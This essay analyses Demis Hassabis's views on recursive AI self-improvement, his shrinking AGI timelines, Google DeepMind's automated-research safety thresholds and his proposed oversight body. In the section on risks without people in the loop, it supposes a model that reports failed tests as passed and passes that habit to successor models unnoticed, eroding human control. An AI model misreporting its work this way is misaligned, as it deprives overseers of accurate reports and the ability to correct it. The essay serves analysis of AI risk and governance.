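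Amodei and Hassabis therefore agree about the first step but differ about what follows from it. Amodei thinks a model that gets better at code and AI research will soon be better at almost everything, while Hassabis thinks it may become superb at whatever a computer can check and improve much more slowly elsewhere. Settling this would require finding out whether training on code and mathematics also makes models better at work that can't be checked quickly, such as choosing a research direction. The Riemann proof cannot settle it, since both men expected success in mathematics.

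By August 2026, many in the industry were acting on Amodei's view. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that laboratories and investors were organising around the possibility that the loop was beginning to close. Lilian Weng, for example, had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Such moves show what well-informed people expect, but a measured result would be stronger evidence that the loop is closing.

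### What Kavukcuoglu says the loop already does

On Google DeepMind's podcast on 19 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu gave the most recent account of Google's progress. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that he said AI agents control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Schock adds that the agents plan these experiments and evaluate the results themselves.

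This goes further than AlphaEvolve, where a person sets up each problem. If agents decide which experiments to run, they are already choosing questions, at least small ones. But people still do a lot of the work. Kavukcuoglu described each generation of Gemini as a one-off, built by hand, and said the laboratory was still far from a complete loop.

Ten days later the Financial Times published an interview in which he credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains. The News International reported that he called it a major factor. This is consistent with what he said on the podcast if he was using the term in the broad sense. The News International describes AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems, but this description seems to be the newspaper's and may not be his.

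موريس (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the interview, also reports that Google will not give up human oversight entirely, because it fears losing control of a superintelligence. This reason for keeping people in the loop differs from Hassabis's obstacles, which are things that AI cannot yet do well and that research may remove. Kavukcuoglu was describing a step that Google intends to keep for people even if AI could do it.

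He gave no measurement in that version of the interview. Radar Digital notes that Google has not disclosed what share of computing power the agents control or how much of the improvement in its models comes from automated research. One way to measure the agents' contribution would be to give two teams the same computing budget and goal, let only one use agents, and compare the models they produce.

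Without a comparison of that kind, other explanations are just as plausible. Kavukcuoglu himself told the Financial Times that nothing had changed overnight. He said the laboratory had worked out which investments it needed six or seven months earlier, and these had gradually produced results. Hassabis was still in charge at that earlier point, in the spring of 2026. The pace of releases is also a poor measure, because the four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, are versions with different balances of speed and depth, not successive generations each built by the last.

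Google also had a reason to make the claim. In October, according to Morris, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day after investors reacted coolly to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. The claim that its models help to build their successors would appeal to those investors. Kavukcuoglu may well be right that AI made an important difference, but outsiders can't tell from his statement whether it sped up the work by 5 per cent or by half.

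Hassabis has said less about the laboratory's progress since he stepped down. He signed the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI, with Shane Legg and James Manyika. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported the forum's launch on 16 September. The essay's summary begins "As we near AGI" and calls for interdisciplinary thinking about what AGI will mean for humanity. In a conversation with Reid Hoffman that autumn, Hassabis still distinguished fields with clear ways to check an answer from other fields, much as he had in Davos. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that he and Hassabis still work very closely together, but that Hassabis's priorities have moved away from research on frontier language models.

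## Whether automated research changes his timelines and his view of risk

Hassabis expects AGI sooner than he did in 2025. His stated reasons concern AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, more than AI that builds better AI.

| When | His estimate | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | around 2030 | about 2030 |
| January 2026 | "still on the same kind of timeline", after a reminder that he had given a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade | even odds by the end of the decade |
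| January 2026, same session | "five to 10 years away" | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | a very good chance within five years | by spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | "probably only a few short years away" | no date |
| August 2026 | "close at hand" | no date |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis has not brought his AGI date forward by loosening his definition of AGI. In spring 2026 he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that AGI is "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", according to Versolexis, and he used almost the same words in July. If anything, his definition has become stricter. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that he sees high scores on today's benchmarks as success at narrow tasks, and that a system must pass his Einstein test to count as general, which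 means working out relativity from earlier science.

Journalists sometimes report his AGI timelines using a looser definition of AGI than his. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) described AGI as AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities. A system could meet that definition and still fail the Einstein test.

### What the January estimate left open

In Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis whether he stood by his estimate of a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade. He did, despite what he called remarkable progress. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he mentioned the self-improvement loop only as something that "could speed things up if that kind of system does work". Later in the session he said "five to 10 years", which doesn't quite fit with his estimate, since the end of the decade was less than five years away. He was probably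 speaking loosely, so small differences between his estimates may mean very little.

A single figure also hides how much a forecast depends on the loop. The following numbers are invented and are not Hassabis's. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 per cent chance of a closed loop, and thinks AGI by 2030 is 90 per cent likely with one and 33 per cent likely without. The overall chance of AGI by 2030 is then

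0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.33 ≈ 0.50

A colleague who thinks the loop makes no difference could also say 50 per cent. If new evidence convinces both that the chance of a closed loop is 60 per cent, the forecaster's estimate rises to about 67 per cent and the colleague's stays at 50.

The forecaster could also reach 67 per cent without changing their mind about the loop, by raising the chance of AGI without a closed loop from 33 to 57 per cent. So an earlier date from Hassabis doesn't show that he thinks the loop is closing. We could tell only if he said how likely he thinks AGI is with a closed loop and without one.

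### Why the date moved

He sounded more confident by April. The Paper (2026) reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* that he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck at the time. In May he told Fast Company Middle East that he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, and he gave the same range in a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026).

Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes this to growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. Hassabis pointed to agents "really happening now", and told Semafor that coding was "starting to work properly". This is the closest he has come to citing self-improvement as a reason, because coding agents also speed up the engineers who build the next model, which he called "soft self-improvement". Axios added that systems were not yet improving on their own.

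Hassabis's language changed more than his predicted dates. In January he called Elon Musk's talk of the singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unofficial summary of a Bloomberg interview. Four months later he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. He explained at Stanford that he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, and that people looking back in ten years might see it this way. He also told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, partly to make governments and economists prepare. His date ranges are therefore a better guide to what he expects than the terms he uses.

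In his August note to staff, which Gruber (2026) quotes, Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life "and now, like many of you, I feel it is close at hand". He called it critical to "get the next steps right", and presented these remarks as the background to handing over daily management. He gave no date in it and did not mention AI doing AI research, so the same caution applies to "close at hand".

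Hassabis gave another estimate in October, in an interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him as saying "It's soon" and reports that he now expected AGI in 2–3 years. 程 presents this as the latest step in a steady countdown from 5–10 years to 3–5 and then 2–3.

Hassabis's estimates have not been entirely consistent. He said "five to 10 years" in the same session in which he stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. The Paper reported that he gave three to five years at Stanford, but according to the transcript, he said 2030 plus or minus a year, which is roughly the same. Since May, the early end of his range has barely moved, from 2029 to late 2028, while the late end has moved from 2031 to late 2029. So the main change is that he no longer expects AGI to take until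 the 2030s.

The Paper links the October estimate partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company. It cites a $2.1 billion funding round and a technical report in which the company's system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules in the hardest cases. The accuracy result is evidence that AI is getting better at science, but it is weak evidence that AI is getting better at building AI, and the funding round is even weaker evidence of that.

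### What could go wrong without people

Hassabis told the Davos audience that a loop without a human in it carries risks "which we should discuss". The conversation moved on to jobs, governments and AI risk in general, and he never said which risks were specific to the loop. In May he again mentioned "risks with that type of system", this time to Axios, but didn't name any.

Hassabis was most specific in his essay of 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for safeguards "to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". He evidently fears that people could lose control of such systems, but he does not describe how that could happen.

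It could happen, for example, through a fault that spreads from model to model. If a model that often reports failed tests as passed picks the training examples for its successor, and nobody reads them, the successor may learn to do the same. It may then write the tests for the next model, and each generation would make the fault harder to find. An engineer could catch the fault early by rerunning a few of the tests by hand, but nobody does this in a closed loop.

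Most of what Hassabis says about danger concerns misuse. In Davos he called AI a dual-purpose technology that bad actors could use for harm. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described current cyber risks as "warning shots". He said that within 18 months these cyber capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models that no government controls. He added that the big laboratories' future proprietary models would also pose risks.

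According to the essay, cyber risks are already here, biological and nuclear risks "may soon emerge", and the problem of controlling self-improving systems is "on the horizon". But self-improvement could bring the other risks forward, because if automated research produces more capable models sooner, governments and companies have less time to prepare for what people might do with them.

Automated research has not visibly changed how worried Hassabis says he is. In July 2025 he told Lex Fridman he had no figure for the probability of catastrophe, because a figure would imply precision nobody has. He said the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. In Davos he said he had been thinking about the risks since DeepMind began, and that making AI technically safe was "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He wrote much the same in July 2026, but added that the field and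 wider society were not giving themselves that time.

Hassabis has become more urgent, mostly because of events that had little to do with self-improvement. Anthropic's Mythos model caught businesses and governments unprepared, and in May he called it "a good warning shot across the bow". In June the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had to negotiate for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. He told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call".

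### How fast he would like it to go

Hassabis would like AGI to arrive later than he expects. In Davos he said a slightly slower pace than even his own timelines predict might be good, so that society could get this right. When Beddoes suggested hoping it would take longer, he replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." She pointed out that he and Amodei could do something about the pace.

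At Stanford he said he thinks one laboratory can't do much alone because they are all in a prisoner's dilemma, where a laboratory that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to one that just releases it. He would have preferred scientists to build AGI together in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checking each step. He thought this might have delayed AGI by ten years, but specialised systems like AlphaFold could have delivered cures for diseases in the meantime.

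A working self-improvement loop would make the dilemma worse. At present, a laboratory that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If each model helped to build the next one faster, a rival that kept going would also have a better model to help it widen its lead.

Hassabis proposes an American standards body for the most advanced models, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous capabilities and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

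The pre-release tests are better suited to detecting the risk of misuse than self-improvement. A self-improvement loop would run inside a laboratory, perhaps for several generations of models, before there was anything to release, so a check 30 days before release could come too late. Hassabis also does not list the ability to automate AI research among the things to test for. A coordinated slowdown would cover work inside the laboratories, but he has not said what would trigger one.

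In October he told The Wall Street Journal that rushing to regulate something people don't yet understand would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong rules are worse than none. This seems consistent with his July plan. He had already said at Stanford that any rule written two years earlier would be out of date, and for this reason his proposed body would update its tests about every quarter.

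### The laboratory's own thresholds

Google DeepMind's rules are more concrete about automated research than Hassabis is. The laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The third version, from September 2025, has two such levels for AI research:

- **Acceleration:** the use of a model in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind recommends security at level 3 of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which should keep out criminal gangs and stop insiders from stealing the model.
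- **Automation:** a model can fully do the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. The recommendation rises to level 4, which should withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

The security levels address the concern that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build even more dangerous ones. Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before it releases a model that has reached a relevant threshold. In 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research capabilities. This covers the gap in Hassabis's proposed body, since the company's own staff and agents would be the first to use a model that automates research.

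Kavukcuoglu's claim that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in Gemini's recent gains raises the question of whether Gemini has reached the acceleration threshold. Gemini may be close to the threshold or past it if the claim is true in a strong sense, but it may be far from it if AI only saved engineers some time. The February 2025 version of the framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The September version gives no number, which leaves Google more room to decide what counts.

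### Too slow or too confident

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thinks AGI is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East. Hassabis reserves the term for a system with every human cognitive ability. Ng would presumably call such a system AGI too, so differing definitions, which often cause disagreements about AGI, are a poor explanation for this one. Stellar Moments reports that Hassabis has a related disagreement with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, over whether transformers, the network design behind today's language models, are a dead end. Hassabis called the dead-end view "clearly wrong".

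Economists have also been sceptical, asking why AI's effects don't show up in GDP. Hassabis replied at Stanford that they should be planning now for ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. This restates his forecast without answering their question.

Wilkins (2025), writing for the technology site Futurism, criticised Hassabis's claim that, with AGI, people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030. Hassabis was more careful at Stanford a year later, when he spoke of travelling to the stars and using the solar system's resources within "the next 10, 20, 30 years". He was thus allowing more time for space colonisation even as he moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

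Amodei thinks Hassabis's timeline is too long. In Davos in January 2026, he guessed that AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, maybe a little longer, which meant 2027 or early 2028. He conceded that Hassabis might be "just right". The range Hassabis gave in October starts less than a year after Amodei's, so they now disagree much less about the date than they did in January.

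Hassabis's general complaint is that his peers are "way too certain". He suggested at Stanford that the public suspects ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of their messages. People could also suspect his own motives, since he chairs Google DeepMind.

Many forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, even superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. But benchmarks are much easier to score than AGI. A model could answer every question on a hard mathematics benchmark and still be unable to come up with a theory like relativity.

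Hassabis's own revisions are a more direct check. A forecaster who can predict which way their next revision will go should make it now. Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that he keeps moving his expected date closer. If he expects to keep doing so, his estimate of two to three years is already too long. But he didn't change his estimate until January and has clearly moved the date only twice since, and two moves in the same direction could easily be chance.
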